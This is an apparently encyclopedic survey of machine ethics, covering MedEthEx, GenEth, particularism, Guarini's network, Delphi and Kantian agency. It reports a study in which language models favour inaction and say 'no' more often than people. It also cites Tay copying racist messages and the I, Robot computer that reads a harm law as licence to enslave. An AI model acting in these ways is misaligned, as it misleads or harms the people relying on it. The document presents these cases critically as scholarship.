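A patient's decision is fully autonomous, in the sense used here, if he understands his condition and what will happen without treatment, if no outside pressure or lack of money forces the choice on him, and if no pain, medication or irrational fear distorts his judgement. This sense of autonomy differs from both Kant's and the engineer's.

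The program describes each option by three scores, one for each duty, on a scale from −2 (a serious violation) to +2 (full satisfaction). For nonmaleficence, −2 means the option will probably lead to severe, preventable harm. Autonomy has only three possible scores: −1 for trying again, +2 for accepting a refusal the worker believes is fully autonomous, and +1 for accepting any other refusal.

Anderson and colleagues trained the program on four cases. They took the right answers from the work of the medical ethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from the ethicist on their team. The scores below are for nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy, in that order.

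| Case | Try again | Accept | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A man refuses a life-saving antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs | +2, +2, −1 | −2, −2, +2 | Accept |
| 2. A man refuses a drug that would only ease a virus's symptoms, because of false rumours about its safety | 0, +1, −1 | 0, −1, +1 | Accept |
| 3. A man refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, having convinced himself that he has no cancer | +1, +1, −1 | −1, −1, +1 | Try again |
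| 4. A man refuses safe surgery for a large growth on his face, apparently because it has made him depressed | 0, +2, −1 | 0, −2, +1 | Try again |

The learning method was inductive logic programming, which finds if-then rules that fit a set of true and false examples. In case 1, the true example is that accepting is preferable to trying again, and the false example is the reverse. For each example, the program subtracts one option's scores from the other's. Subtracting the scores for trying again from those for accepting in case 1 gives (−4, −4, +3).

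The program starts with the absurd hypothesis that every option is preferable to every other. It then raises the minimum difference that it requires on one duty or another until no false example fits. If that also excludes a true example, it adds an alternative set of minimums to cover it. After four cases it had four sets, and one option is preferable to another if the differences satisfy any row of this table:

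| Row | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | any | any | at least +3 |
| B | at least −1 | at least −3 | at least −1 |
| C | at least +1 | any | at least −2 |
| D | any | at least +3 | at least −2 |

The health worker should challenge a refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either violate nonmaleficence to any degree or seriously violate beneficence.

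An invented case that was not in the training set shows how the rule works. A man refuses an antibiotic for a minor infection because he has confused it with a drug he is allergic to. Going without it will probably do him some harm, but taking it would not otherwise improve his life. Trying again to persuade him scores (+1, 0, −1), and accepting his refusal scores (−1, 0, +1). Subtracting the second score from the first gives (+2, 0, −2), which satisfies row C. The program also checks the reverse, (−2, 0, +2), which satisfies no row. It therefore recommends trying again, which seems right.

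The rule gave the answer that the ethicists considered correct in all 14 of the remaining cases. But there are only 18 cases, because the dilemma allows three levels of harm, three of lost benefit and two of autonomy. In half of them the refusal is fully autonomous, and under row A the worker must accept it even if the patient will die. In the other nine, she should accept the refusal in two and try again in seven. Ross could have granted that a short rule fits 18 cases. He denied that any principle settles conflicts between duties in general, and MedEthEx did not test that.

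### Why not just use weights?

A simpler method, suggested by Gips's formula, is to give each duty a weight and add up the scores. The Andersons rejected this method, and two of their cases show why. Let *n*, *b* and *a* be the weights of nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy.

- In case 1, accepting wins only if 3a > 4n + 4b.
- In case 3, trying again wins only if 2n + 2b > 2a, which means that 4n + 4b > 4a.

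Together these require 3a > 4a, which is impossible if autonomy has a positive weight.

The proof depends on the scale, though. If accepting a fully autonomous refusal scored +10 instead of +2, weights of 1.2, 0.8 and 1 would give the Andersons' answer in all 18 cases. No medical fact determines whether full autonomy should score 2 or 10, so whoever chooses the scale is already deciding how much autonomy matters.

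### From giving advice to acting on it

MedEthEx left the decision to a human, but EthEl, a system for elder care, used the same rule to decide when to remind a patient to take medication and when to tell an overseer, usually a doctor, that the patient had refused. The doctor entered the time of the dose, the maximum harm and benefit at stake, and how many hours it would take for the harm to occur or the benefit to be lost. The scores therefore changed over time, so disturbing the patient might not be justified soon after a missed dose but might be a few hours later.

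The Andersons then put the principle into Nao, a small humanoid robot that could walk to a patient, bring the medicine, talk, and e-mail the overseer. In *Robot Be Good*, Anderson and Anderson (2010) wrote that they believed Nao was the first robot to rely on an ethical principle to determine its actions. The demonstration showed that this could be done but did not test whether patients did better as a result.

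Under the principle in their article, the robot should challenge a patient's decision whenever accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the duty to promote the patient's welfare. This leaves out MedEthEx's condition that the refusal is not fully autonomous. On this wording, the robot should keep challenging the man who refuses antibiotics on religious grounds, though MedEthEx used his refusal as the model of one to accept. The Andersons may have simplified the rule for a popular magazine, and a reminder is milder than a doctor's pressure, but the missing condition was the one that protected patients whose refusals were fully autonomous.

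They also imagined a fuller version of EthEl that would use a principle to decide what to do throughout the day. It would leave its charger once its duty to help outweighed its duty to maintain itself, and interrupt its rounds to fetch a nurse for a resident in distress. In a later chapter, Anderson and Anderson stressed that the robot would use the principle to select the best action at each moment, rather than only to check whether an action was acceptable. Powers gave principles a smaller role, since he wanted them only to classify actions.

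### GenEth

The medical programs began with duties that somebody had already chosen. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) presents a program that works out the duties through a dialogue with an ethicist. The ethicist enters a case, identifies the features that matter, scores how strongly each is present, and says which action is better. If two cases have the same scores but opposite answers, the program reports a contradiction, and the ethicist has to add a feature or use a finer scale.

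Their main example was a car deciding whether to take control from its driver. They entered six cases into the program. In one, the driver is speeding to get a passenger to hospital, and the car should leave him in control. In another, he has not begun to brake for a person in the road, and the car should take over. The program produced a rule under which an action is preferable if it meets any of five conditions, such as doing better at keeping the car in its lane or at preventing imminent harm to people.

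Each of those two conditions is sufficient by itself, so the rule can contradict itself outside the six cases. A driver might swerve out of his lane to avoid a child, and taking control might mean steering back. Taking control would then be preferable because it does better at keeping the car in its lane, but leaving the driver alone would also be preferable because it does better at preventing harm. The rule would rank each action above the other. Anderson and Anderson acknowledged that a rule from so few cases would not cover everything. GenEth would revise the rule if an ethicist entered this case, but someone would have to think of the case before a car encountered it.

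GenEth's developers tested it with what they called an Ethical Turing Test, which compares a program's answers with those of ethicists. Five ethicists answered 28 questions about medication reminders, refusals of treatment, search and rescue, and driving. They agreed with the program in 123 of 140 answers, or about 88%, and a majority agreed with it on every question.

This result is weaker than it sounds, because about 60% of the questions were cases the program had been trained on. One of the five ethicists was also the project's own, and agreed with the program every time. Without that ethicist's answers, agreement falls to 95 out of 112, or about 85%. The ethicists disagreed most about refusals of treatment, the dilemma in MedEthEx, although the Andersons had started there because they expected agreement. The Andersons replied that a machine was less likely to have to make such a sensitive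 decision by itself.

### What became of the approach

The Andersons continued to defend it and published a journal version, *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson 2018). MedEthEx never got beyond a prototype. A later medical adviser, METHAD, also uses Beauchamp and Childress's principles, but it uses a fuzzy cognitive map instead of inductive logic programming. This is a machine-learning model that represents the factors in a decision as a network of causes. *METHAD*, the project page of the IEAI, a research institute in Munich, describes the system as also being a prototype, meant to support physicians, and lists the project as finished.

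Meanwhile, most of AI moved to deep learning, which trains large neural networks on large datasets. In the interview *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), Michael Anderson said that deep learning did not seem to have much to offer here, because it needs copious data and ethics provides very little. That view no longer holds up, since a language model can now discuss any of the four training cases without special training in medical ethics. But it does not normally come with a short rule that people can read, check for consistency and trace back to the cases behind it, which is what the Andersons most wanted.

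### Whose judgement the rule contains

Hooker and Kim developed their principles partly as an alternative to the Andersons' reliance on intuition. They argued that an intuition is not an argument and that morally irrelevant details can sway it. They also doubted that ethicists' intuitions are better than anyone else's, though they admitted that the review they cited dealt with whether ethicists' behaviour matches their beliefs and did not directly study their intuitions. And if people want machines to make decisions because human judgement is unreliable, it seems odd to train the machines on human judgement.

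Michael Anderson argues that ethics has experts like any other academic discipline, and that people overlook this because everyone makes ethical decisions daily. Ross went deeper, holding that the convictions of thoughtful people are the data of ethics, as sense-perceptions are the data of science. He accepted that we sometimes have to reject a conviction, but only because it conflicts with others that stand up better to reflection.

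Ross seems right that nobody, including Hooker and Kim, can do without moral convictions as data. McDonald's case of the last piece of brie is a problem for their autonomy principle only because we are confident that the guest who took it did nothing wrong. Their criticism of the Andersons is stronger when it concerns particular scores. In one of the Andersons' cases, a patient refuses a drug that would make him slightly more comfortable, and a machine must decide whether to notify the overseer. The Andersons say it should not, because notifying would violate his autonomy. Hooker and Kim found no support for this in Buchanan and Brock beyond those two writers' expert opinion. Under Hooker and Kim's own principle, notifying violates the patient's autonomy only if it interferes with something he plans to do.

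Their view is probably too narrow, since a patient can reasonably resent a machine that reports on him even if nothing else happens. But people can disagree about this, and someone has already answered the question by assigning a negative number before the learning program receives the case.

MedEthEx has the same difficulty with its most important score. The program's questions help the user, but someone still has to decide that the religious man's refusal is fully autonomous and the cancer patient's is not. To a doctor who does not share the man's religion, his belief may look much like an irrational fear. MedEthEx uses a rule to balance the duties, which Ross left to judgement, but the scores that determine the result still require judgement.

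Hooker and Kim also argued that the scores cannot handle cases involving many people. Suppose a company could benefit 10,000 people by falsely testifying against a manager and sending her to prison. To forbid this, they said, the Andersons would have to score the violation of her autonomy at −10,001, although the same violation would need only −2 if one person benefited. The Andersons' rule does not add up scores, however, so this objection does not defeat it. Row A already makes a fully autonomous refusal decisive however much harm and lost benefit would result, and a similar row could protect the manager. But MedEthEx never had to weigh one person's claims against another's, because its dilemma concerns only the patient.

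### Narrow settings and expert agreement

The rule covers only three duties and two options, even if it is right for refusals of treatment. Anderson and colleagues discuss whether any finite set of principles could be enough, and whether a machine might fail to notice that a situation raises an ethical question. Susan Anderson replied that, for the foreseeable future, machines would work in particular domains that each have a limited number of relevant features. She also thought a machine need not identify which situations are ethical ones, because every action it takes towards people is better or worse and should fall under its principle.

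The second reply is good, but the first no longer holds. One language model may now advise the same person about a diet and a divorce. Its makers cannot collect agreed cases for every domain and then learn a rule for each, and the model could not rely on a rule for one domain when a question about diet turns out to be about an eating disorder. Some philosophers go further and deny that right judgement depends on general principles, even within a single domain.

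The answers used to train MedEthEx and the answers used to test it came from the same body of expert opinion, so the 14 correct answers show that the rule extends that opinion consistently, not that the opinion is true. Anderson and colleagues mention that medicine had only recently moved away from a paternalistic model, in which the doctor decides. If they had trained the program on the consensus of an earlier generation, it might well have learned to override patients more often, and it would have passed a test based on that consensus just as easily.

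The Andersons could reply that their rules, like Ross's convictions, are open to revision, and that GenEth at least shows where ethicists differ. The Andersons held that machines should not make decisions where ethicists disagree. Hooker and Kim objected that a machine may be unable to abstain, since doing nothing is also a choice. For example, a car about to crash must either keep going or try to brake or swerve.

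Susan Anderson originally thought that machines should not act autonomously where lives were at stake, because ethicists disagree about such cases. By 2021 she had changed her mind about driverless cars, and suggested asking the public what these cars should do when someone may die. The majority's view would then be adopted, probably society by society, though she did not argue that the majority would be right. She reasoned that people might then accept driverless cars, which she expected to cause fewer deaths than human drivers.

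## The view that moral conduct cannot be captured in principles

Ross replaced Kant's one principle with several. The British philosopher Jonathan Dancy thinks moral theory should have gone further. *Jonathan Dancy's Particularism* (Paya, 2008) quotes a 1983 passage in which he describes a progression from the view that there is one moral principle, to the view that there are many, to the view that there are none. On this last view, called moral particularism, a longer list of principles would not help, whether it had seven, 27, or even 207 (Berker, *Particular Reasons*). If particularists are right, anyone who tries to govern a machine by building in moral principles has misunderstood the task, whichever principles they choose.

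### Reasons that change sides

Ross allowed other duties to outweigh a promise, but he thought a promise always counts in favour of keeping it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism*, modern particularists have used Ross as both an inspiration and a foil. They disagree with him here because they think a feature that counts for an act in one case may count against it in another.

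Pleasure is one of Dancy's examples. The fact that I would enjoy doing something is usually a reason to do it. But if a boy squashes worms for fun, his enjoyment makes what he does worse. Sometimes a reason disappears. If I have borrowed a book from you, I normally have a reason to return it to you, but not if I discover that you stole it from the library.

In *Ethics Without Principles* (2004), Dancy bases particularism on this idea, which he calls holism about reasons. Donnan (2008) takes from the book a definition of particularism that is a little more cautious than the 1983 slogan. On this definition, particularism is only the claim that moral thought does not depend on "a suitable supply of moral principles". Even this would be a problem for most of the designs so far. The Andersons' learned rule, for example, never counts a higher score on a duty against an option, so it cannot represent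 pleasure that makes an act worse.

The obvious reply is to write the exceptions into the principle, as in "killing is wrong, except in self-defence", an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*. Particularists answer that the facts of the case still make the killing permissible, and that the principle merely matches those facts. A programmer could accept this, since she needs only a principle that always matches the facts, but she would worry that the list of exceptions might never end.

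Crisp (2007) offers a better reply in *Ethics without reasons?*, arguing that the reasons in Dancy's examples are not ultimate. Borrowing the book mattered only because the book was yours, and when it turns out not to be yours, the deeper reason was never there. Crisp also thinks that some reasons always count the same way. An animal's suffering, for instance, always seems to count against an act that would cause it. This reply works well for the book example but less well for a programmer who has to deal with the worms. She could say that only *innocent* pleasure counts in favour of an act, but her machine would then have to recognise innocence.

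Dancy discussed machines in 2011, in an online exchange about Colin Allen's *The Future of Moral Machines*. He wrote that we want machines that do what a wise or virtuous person would do, and that the further claim that they must do it by following principles is an optional piece of theory. He argued, for example, that no general criteria settle whether someone was negligent, and that American law rightly leaves the question to juries. People who have the concept can tell case by case. He thought that a connectionist machine might learn to do this from past cases, much as children do. Engineers could then copy what it had learned into other machines, whereas each person has to learn it for himself. Such copying is now routine, since every copy of a language model comes with the same training.

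### Churchland's trained perception

The philosopher Paul Churchland, to whom Gips had referred his readers, argues in *Rules* that moral knowledge is a skill, closer to playing basketball than to knowing a legal code. He notes that adult chimpanzees will scold a juvenile that steals food from an infant, though they have no language for stating a rule. Churchland's aunt Betty lost all use of language after a stroke, but she still comforted tearful children and shared out pastries fairly. He also recalls a congressman who defended the public display of the Ten Commandments as the foundation of morality but could name only three when a comedian asked him to list them.

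Churchland also argues that following rules would be too slow. A basketball player who had memorised 10,000 rules could never find the relevant one in time to make a pass, and social life often moves just as fast. He thinks the brain keeps up because it works like a trained neural network. He illustrates this with a toy network that recognises emotions in faces. It has 4,096 input cells, each connected to 80 cells in a middle layer, which makes 327,680 connections. Each connection strengthens or weakens its own small part of the signal. Training adjusts the connections until a happy face activates the output cell for happiness, though no connection contains a rule about smiles.

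Churchland (1998) suggests that moral training works in the same way. It divides the brain's possible patterns of activity into regions for lying, cheating, stealing and so on, each with a typical case, or prototype, at its centre. We understand a new situation by matching it to the nearest prototype. For example, a schoolgirl sees Johnny take a banana from the lunch bag next to Michael, thinks it is theft, and tells Johnny off. But Michael may have stolen the banana from Johnny earlier. If she learns this, she will see the same act as the recovery of stolen property. On Churchland's account, moral arguments usually proceed like this, with each side pointing out features that make the case look more like one prototype than another.

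Churchland's evidence suggests that people do not normally consult rules when they act well, but rules may still describe what they do. Most people speak grammatically without being able to state the grammar, and Aunt Betty's pastries may have fitted the rule "equal shares" perfectly. The argument from speed applies even less to machines. Churchland estimates that computers are about a trillion times as fast as brains, and he says this speed allowed the chess computer Deep Blue to beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by applying rules. A machine might therefore follow moral rules even if no human ever has.

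### Guarini's network

Neural networks also came up when critics asked Dancy how anyone could learn right from wrong without principles. If right acts have nothing in common except being right, no number of examples could prepare a learner for the next case. If they do share some pattern, it looks like a principle, even if it is too long for anyone to state. In *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999), Dancy replied that his critics wrongly assumed that learning requires similarities only a believer in principles can accept. According to an abstract for a talk at IPM, a research institute in Tehran, the more radical kinds of particularism would defeat neural networks as well as rule-based programs. This seems right, since a network can learn only if its examples are relevant to the next case.

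The philosopher Marcello Guarini put Dancy's suggestion to the test. Guarini (2006), in *Particularism and the Classification and Reclassification of Moral Cases*, trained a small network to classify moral cases without giving it any moral principles. Guarini (2013), in *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences*, describes a later version in more detail. In every case, Jack or Jill either kills the other or allows the other to die. Three of them are:

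- Jill kills Jack to make money (impermissible).
- Jack allows Jill to die out of revenge (impermissible).
- Jill kills Jack in self-defence and to defend the innocent, and many innocent people live as a result (permissible).

The network could receive two people, two actions, six motives and eight consequences, each encoded as a string of numbers. It read a case one phrase at a time. Its 24 hidden units built a representation of the case, and another 24 units stored a copy of the hidden units' previous state as a short-term memory. A single output unit gave the verdict: 1 for permissible or −1 for impermissible. In training, the program compared the output with the verdict Guarini wanted and adjusted the connections to reduce the error.

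Guarini tried two ways of training a network to classify cases as permissible or impermissible. He either gave it a verdict only at the end of each case or trained it to classify the case as the phrases arrived, so that a new motive or consequence might change its answer. Training on partial cases was always faster, and it worked for some networks that the other method could not train at all. He trained the later version on 59 cases and tested it on another 267. When he examined the activity of the hidden units, the permissible and impermissible cases fell on opposite sides of a line.

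Changing a verdict proved harder than reaching one. Guarini's example comes from the philosopher Judith Thomson. You wake up in hospital connected to a violinist, whose admirers kidnapped you because he will die unless he can use your kidneys for nine months. Most people think you may disconnect yourself. Thomson argued that if so, a woman pregnant because of rape may have an abortion. Some people at first accept the verdict about the violinist but reject the one about abortion, because they think abortion is killing and disconnecting is only letting die. Some of them change their minds when they see how similar the cases are.

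Guarini trained his network to reproduce the combination of views that these people start with. In one case, Jill kills Jack to free herself from an imposed burden, and is spared nine months in bed and an invasion of her privacy. The network classified this as impermissible, as he had trained it to. But its internal representation of the case was closer to the permissible cases than to the impermissible ones, on a measure that allows for how widely each group is spread. The network therefore represented the similarity that moves people, but it had no way to detect that it was treating similar cases differently, or to check whether some difference between them justified this.

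A person who asks that question is already using the principle that like cases deserve like treatment. She must also say what makes the cases alike. In 2006 Guarini concluded that a network might be able to classify cases without principles, but that reclassifying them was more problematic. In *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* he argued that people compare cases using principles short enough to state, each identifying a feature that counts for or against an act.

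Guarini thought such principles also described what his network had learned. Killing pushed a case towards "impermissible" even when something else outweighed it, which fits Ross's view much better than Dancy's. This is only weak evidence against Dancy, because a network learns whatever pattern its examples contain, and Guarini chose the examples. If he had included enough cases like the boy and the worms, the network might have learned that a reason for an act in one case can be a reason against it in another.

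### Which facts matter

Guarini also chose the network's inputs. He included Jill's motive but not the colour of her coat, because he already knew which of them mattered. Someone had likewise already described the cases for Thomas Shultz's program, Moral Reasoner, in the terms its rules used. Shultz (1990), in *A Rule Based Model of Judging Harm-doing*, reports that the program's verdicts agreed substantially with those of courts in fairly difficult cases, and that it did better still on simpler cases from traditional cultures. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Moral Reasoner* (1994) contains 202 cases for testing whether such a program can judge guilt. Because the cases were prepared in this way, the program's success is a weaker counterexample to Dancy's remarks about negligence than it appears.

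A machine at work has to produce its own description of the situation. Suppose a hospital robot must not let patients come to harm, and it sees a cup of tea beside a bed. The tea usually doesn't matter, but it may matter a great deal if the patient is about to have a general anaesthetic. A programmer could add a rule about tea before operations, but that rule wouldn't cover a visitor's sandwich, or the patient in the next bed who ought to be drinking more. A rule to attend to anything that might cause harm would cover every case, but the robot could apply it only if it could already tell what might cause harm. The problem of relevance is that a rule-follower must first see which facts bear on the rule, and no further rule lists them all.

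Sharkey (2017), in *Can we program or train robots to be good?*, asked how a robot could even recognise harm. Her examples included Alan Winfield's 2014 experiments, in which one robot tried to keep others, which stood in for people, from entering a "hole". It predicted where each would go and moved to block its path, though it sometimes dithered when two needed rescuing at once. The programmers had marked the hole as dangerous in advance, so the robot did not have to discover the danger itself. Sharkey also cited a 2009 observation that machines still could not reliably understand natural language. She concluded that it was more responsible to keep robots out of situations that demand moral competence than to go on trying to make them morally competent.

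Her point about language no longer holds. Input's *Researchers are trying to teach AI to make ethical decisions* describes an early model, trained on ordinary texts, that could distinguish killing time, which is acceptable, from killing people, which is not. A current language model given a description of the tea and the operation will easily connect them. The general claim that a machine cannot identify what is morally relevant in a case described to it is therefore false. It is less clear how reliably machines do this when nobody has pointed out what matters.

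Daniel Kilov and colleagues tested this in *Discerning What Matters* (2025), which compared six language models with ordinary people and professional philosophers. Besides checking verdicts, they assessed whether each could identify the morally relevant features of a case, weigh them, connect them to reasons, reach a coherent judgement and notice when information was missing. On the short vignettes used in most earlier studies, the models generally did better than the ordinary people. Such vignettes, like Guarini's list of phrases, already leave out much of the irrelevant detail. The researchers then wrote new cases in which the relevant facts were buried among irrelevant ones, and several of the models did significantly worse than people.

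A machine can also respond to details that should not matter. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025), Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder gave 22 dilemmas to several language models and to 285 Americans. The models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. In a second study, with 474 people, most of the models also leaned towards answering "no", so their advice could flip when the researchers reworded the question. For example, such a model might answer "no" both when someone asks whether to report a colleague and when she asks whether to keep quiet. The researchers found both biases again in a third study, with 491 people, which used everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit.

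Newer models have replaced the ones in these studies and may well do better. Even the older results count against the view that machines would never get this far. They also give Churchland's view fairly good support, because the models acquired most of their ability from examples of human language rather than from a list of relevant facts.

### Rules read too strictly or too freely

Once a machine has the facts, it still has to interpret the words of its principle. Arvan, in *Mental Time-Travel, Semantic Flexibility, and A.I. Ethics*, argues that this is a problem for any principle, even a correct one. A programmer implementing Kant's formula of humanity, for example, might define "using someone merely as a means" strictly, as physically damaging anyone who is not physically damaging someone else. The machine would then refuse to push a child out of the path of a lorry if the push would bruise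 her.

The programmer might instead leave the machine free to interpret the formula. Philosophers have variously read it as allowing only treatment that people actually consent to, could consent to, or would rationally agree to from an impartial standpoint. A patient who refuses a safe and useful operation doesn't actually consent, but perhaps he would if he were rational and impartial. A machine that can choose its reading can therefore use Kant's formula to justify either operating on him or leaving him alone. Arvan gives the example of the film *I, Robot*, in which a computer interprets a law against harming people as permission to enslave them for their own good.

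Arvan uses the same film to show what is wrong with strict readings, but his example of the bruised child does this better. In the film, a robot at a car crash saves a detective and lets a girl drown because it calculates that the detective is more likely to survive. Arvan describes the girl's chances as slightly lower, but they are 11% to the detective's 45%, and many human rescuers might make the same choice.

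Arvan calls the problem a trilemma because a machine might also learn what moral words mean from how people behave. He fears that it would learn our failings too, and that a very capable machine would magnify them. He proposes that machines do what he thinks people do: imagine various possible pasts and futures, and keep renegotiating the meaning of a principle with one another. This describes reasonably well how terms like "due care" or "cruelty" get their meaning over time. But the result of a negotiation depends on who takes part and how much power they have, and Arvan expects machines to have a lot of power.

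### Sparrow on moral authority

The objections so far are about whether a machine would reach the right answer. The philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks something would be missing even if it did. In *Why machines cannot be moral* (2021), he imagines a man called Adam, whose father is in a coma. If the doctors stop treatment, the father will probably die and his organs could save three people. If they continue, he will probably live another ten years in worse health. Adam consults an app that very accurately predicts what a panel of ethicists would advise. He follows its advice and sleeps well.

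Most readers will feel that Adam has behaved badly, or at least shallowly. But nobody thinks it shallow to calculate mortgage interest with an app, or to trust a good garage about a strange engine noise. Sparrow, drawing on the Australian philosopher Raimond Gaita, explains the difference by saying that moral problems are personal. It doesn't matter who calculates the interest, because anyone who does it correctly gets the same result. Adam's decision, however, remains his own whoever advises him, and any remorse he later feels will be about what *he* did.

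On this view, advice is personal too. The same sentence can be profound from someone who has lived through a similar choice and banal on a tea towel. People earn moral authority by the lives they have led and by how seriously they speak. A machine has led no such life, so it lacks that authority. Sparrow also thinks we can't make sense of a machine feeling remorse, so no decision could be a decision *for it* in the way that Adam's is for him. He concludes that machines can't be ethical, and that the people who design and use them must answer for what the machines do.

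Adam's behaviour is weaker evidence for this than it looks. He would have been just as shallow if he had phoned a wise aunt and done what she said without thinking. If he had read the app's reasons, argued with them and come to agree, it would be much less obvious that he had done anything wrong. Sparrow allows that a book can help someone think about a dilemma, and a machine that answers questions can surely help more.

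People also seem willing to give weight to advice from a source that has not lived a life. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), Danica Dillion and colleagues had 900 Americans assess advice on 50 dilemmas that readers had sent to "The Ethicist", a newspaper column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. The participants rated advice from the model GPT-4o as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. Sparrow could reply that fluent prose misled them, and a survey can't rule that out.

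His argument about remorse is stronger, but it concerns responsibility. He accepts that a machine's choices can have better or worse consequences and can show people more or less respect. So even if he is right that a machine could never be sorry, an artificial moral agent could still exist and behave well, because such an agent need not be responsible for what it does.

### Why learning from people is not enough

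If the particularists are right, designers might give up on principles and train machines on human judgements instead. Kim and colleagues argue that this derives an "ought" from an "is", because it bases morality on what people happen to do or approve of. Their example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter to learn conversation from users. Some users sent it racist and misogynistic messages, and it began to write similar ones. The researchers in Input's report also trained their machines on texts published between 1510 and 2009, and found that moral views had changed a great deal over that time. A machine trained only on the older texts would have learned the morality of their period, with no evidence in its training data that any of it was wrong.

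Choosing better teachers doesn't help much. Kim and colleagues cite research showing that unconscious prejudice affects people who sincerely reject it, and studies that support Hooker and Kim's earlier doubts about ethicists' intuitions. Somebody has to decide which judgements are good enough to learn from, and Kim and colleagues point out that the procedure is circular if the trained system makes that decision.

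The argument works best against machines that copy behaviour. A training case labelled "wrong" already contains a moral judgement, so a machine that learns from it isn't deriving an "ought" from facts alone. Churchland can therefore deny the charge. He insists that a theory of the brain can't replace moral theory, and he says artificial networks learn from a "teacher" program that measures their mistakes. But measuring mistakes requires a standard for what counts as one, and his theory of learning doesn't supply that standard.

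Without a standard, it is also hard to check what a machine has learned. The University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Can a Machine Learn Morality?* describes how the psychologist Joseph Austerweil tested Delphi, a system trained on people's moral judgements. According to Delphi's answers, he should not kill one person to save another, should kill one to save 100, and should not kill one to save 101. We can tell that at least one of the last two answers is wrong, even without knowing whether killing one to save 100 is right, because we accept the principle that saving one more life can't by itself turn a right act into a wrong one.

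A particularist could reply that we only need to compare Delphi's answers with our own judgement of each case. Dancy also thinks that people can be reliable without principles. The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of *Ethics without Principles* illustrates this with Gerry, who is predictable because he accepts certain principles, and Patty, who is predictable because she reliably judges the reasons in each case. Most of us know and trust people like Patty, but only because we have watched them for years and they had much the same upbringing as we did. Nobody could have predicted Delphi's answer about 101 people from its answer about 100. Principles are useful for checking an unfamiliar machine that will face millions of cases, even if the machine doesn't use them to decide.

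### Combining principles with learning

Kim and colleagues report that Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen were the first to recommend a hybrid of top-down and bottom-up design, in which a machine learns from experience and principles correct what it learns. In the exchange with Dancy, Allen expressed some sympathy for particularism. He suggested that ethical theories might be mainly useful for assessing actions afterwards, by asking about welfare, respect or whether everyone could act in the same way. He treated these as rules of thumb, worth checking because a feature that mattered in one case might matter in the next. He agreed with Dancy that no higher principle settles conflicts between such rules.

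A hybrid can also correct the judgements before a machine learns from them. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, developed a method of this kind for deciding who should receive a donated kidney. They grant that the public is sometimes misinformed, confused or biased, and propose asking what people would say if they were not. This is sensible, but somebody has to decide what counts as a bias. If most people would give a kidney to a young mother before an elderly bachelor, the survey can't show whether that preference is a prejudice or a sound moral judgement.

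Kim and colleagues separate learning from moral judgment more strictly. In their design, learning only establishes facts. Suppose a driverless ambulance plans to use its siren whenever this would get it to its destination sooner. Under the generalisation principle, the plan is acceptable only if the siren would still save time if every ambulance used it on every trip. That depends on how drivers would respond, which a learning system can work out from data. If drivers would start to ignore sirens, the plan fails the test, and the ambulance should use its siren only when it has a better reason.

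This avoids deriving an "ought" from an "is", and it lets people inspect the principle separately from the data. But it still faces the problem of relevance. "Use the siren whenever it saves time" fails, while "use the siren when a patient may die" presumably passes, so the verdict depends on which facts go into the plan. The ambulance has to identify the patient's condition as relevant before the principle can help. Trained language models are now much better at identifying relevant facts than the rule-based systems that Kim and colleagues had in mind. Some developers of language models combine principles with learning in another way, by using written principles in training.

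## The view that a programmed machine cannot, or should not, be a Kantian moral agent

Kant would have denied that the driverless ambulance that tests its plans before using its siren was a moral agent, even if it never broke its principle, because it lacks the kind of freedom he thought morality requires. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), he rejected the view that an act is free as long as its causes lie inside the agent. By that standard, he argued, a clock is free because it moves its own hands. If we had no other freedom, ours would be no better than that of a turnspit, a clockwork device for roasting meat that turns by itself once someone has wound it up.

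Kant objected that I can't change the past. My act has a cause, which had an earlier cause, and so on back to events before my birth. If past events settle what I do now, it hardly matters that the last few of them happened in my head. Lisa Benossi and Sven Bernecker, in a chapter of Kim and Schönecker's *Kant and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), note that Kant called the appeal to inner causes a "wretched subterfuge".

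Kant required moral agents to have transcendental freedom, the power to begin a series of events without being determined to do so by any earlier event. Nobody can observe this power, because everything we observe has a cause. Kant thought we learn of it through duty. Suppose a prince threatens to hang a man unless he gives false evidence against an honest person. The man may not be sure that he would refuse, but he will admit that he could, because he knows that he ought to.

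To make room for such freedom, Kant looked at human acts from two standpoints. The man's refusal has causes like any other event when seen as part of the world of the senses, but it comes from his reason when seen as the act of a rational being in an "intelligible" world outside space and time. This makes the case of machines harder to settle than the turnspit example suggests. A scientist would find only natural causes in the man, just as she would in a robot, so a Kantian who wants to exclude the robot has to name something else that the man has and the robot lacks.

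### Giving the law to itself

An autonomous will gives itself its law, but a machine seems to get its law from programmers. Manna and Nath (2021), in *Kantian Moral Agency and the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that a machine's instructions are hypothetical imperatives, because programmers choose them to make users happy. They add that even the categorical imperative, if it could be programmed, would become another command for reaching a goal. Benossi and Bernecker think a machine's law comes from what Kant called an "alien hand", whether it is hard-wired or learned from data.

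Manna and Nath's version of the argument does not work. They point out that hypothetical imperatives have an "if-then" form and that machines run on rules of this form. But "if you have made a promise, keep it" has the same form and is not hypothetical, because it does not depend on what the agent wants. A user's happiness is also the wrong sort of goal for their argument, because Kant, in a passage they quote, traces heteronomous principles to self-love, the pursuit of one's *own* happiness. He considered it a duty to help other people be happy.

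The "alien hand" objection is better, but it seems to apply to people too, since other people teach us our principles. Stahl (2004), in *Information, Ethics, and Computers*, observes that people become moral agents through socialisation and learning, and Kant wrote that virtue can and must be taught. A girl whose parents taught her not to lie is not heteronomous for that reason, though she would be if she told the truth only because they had told her to.

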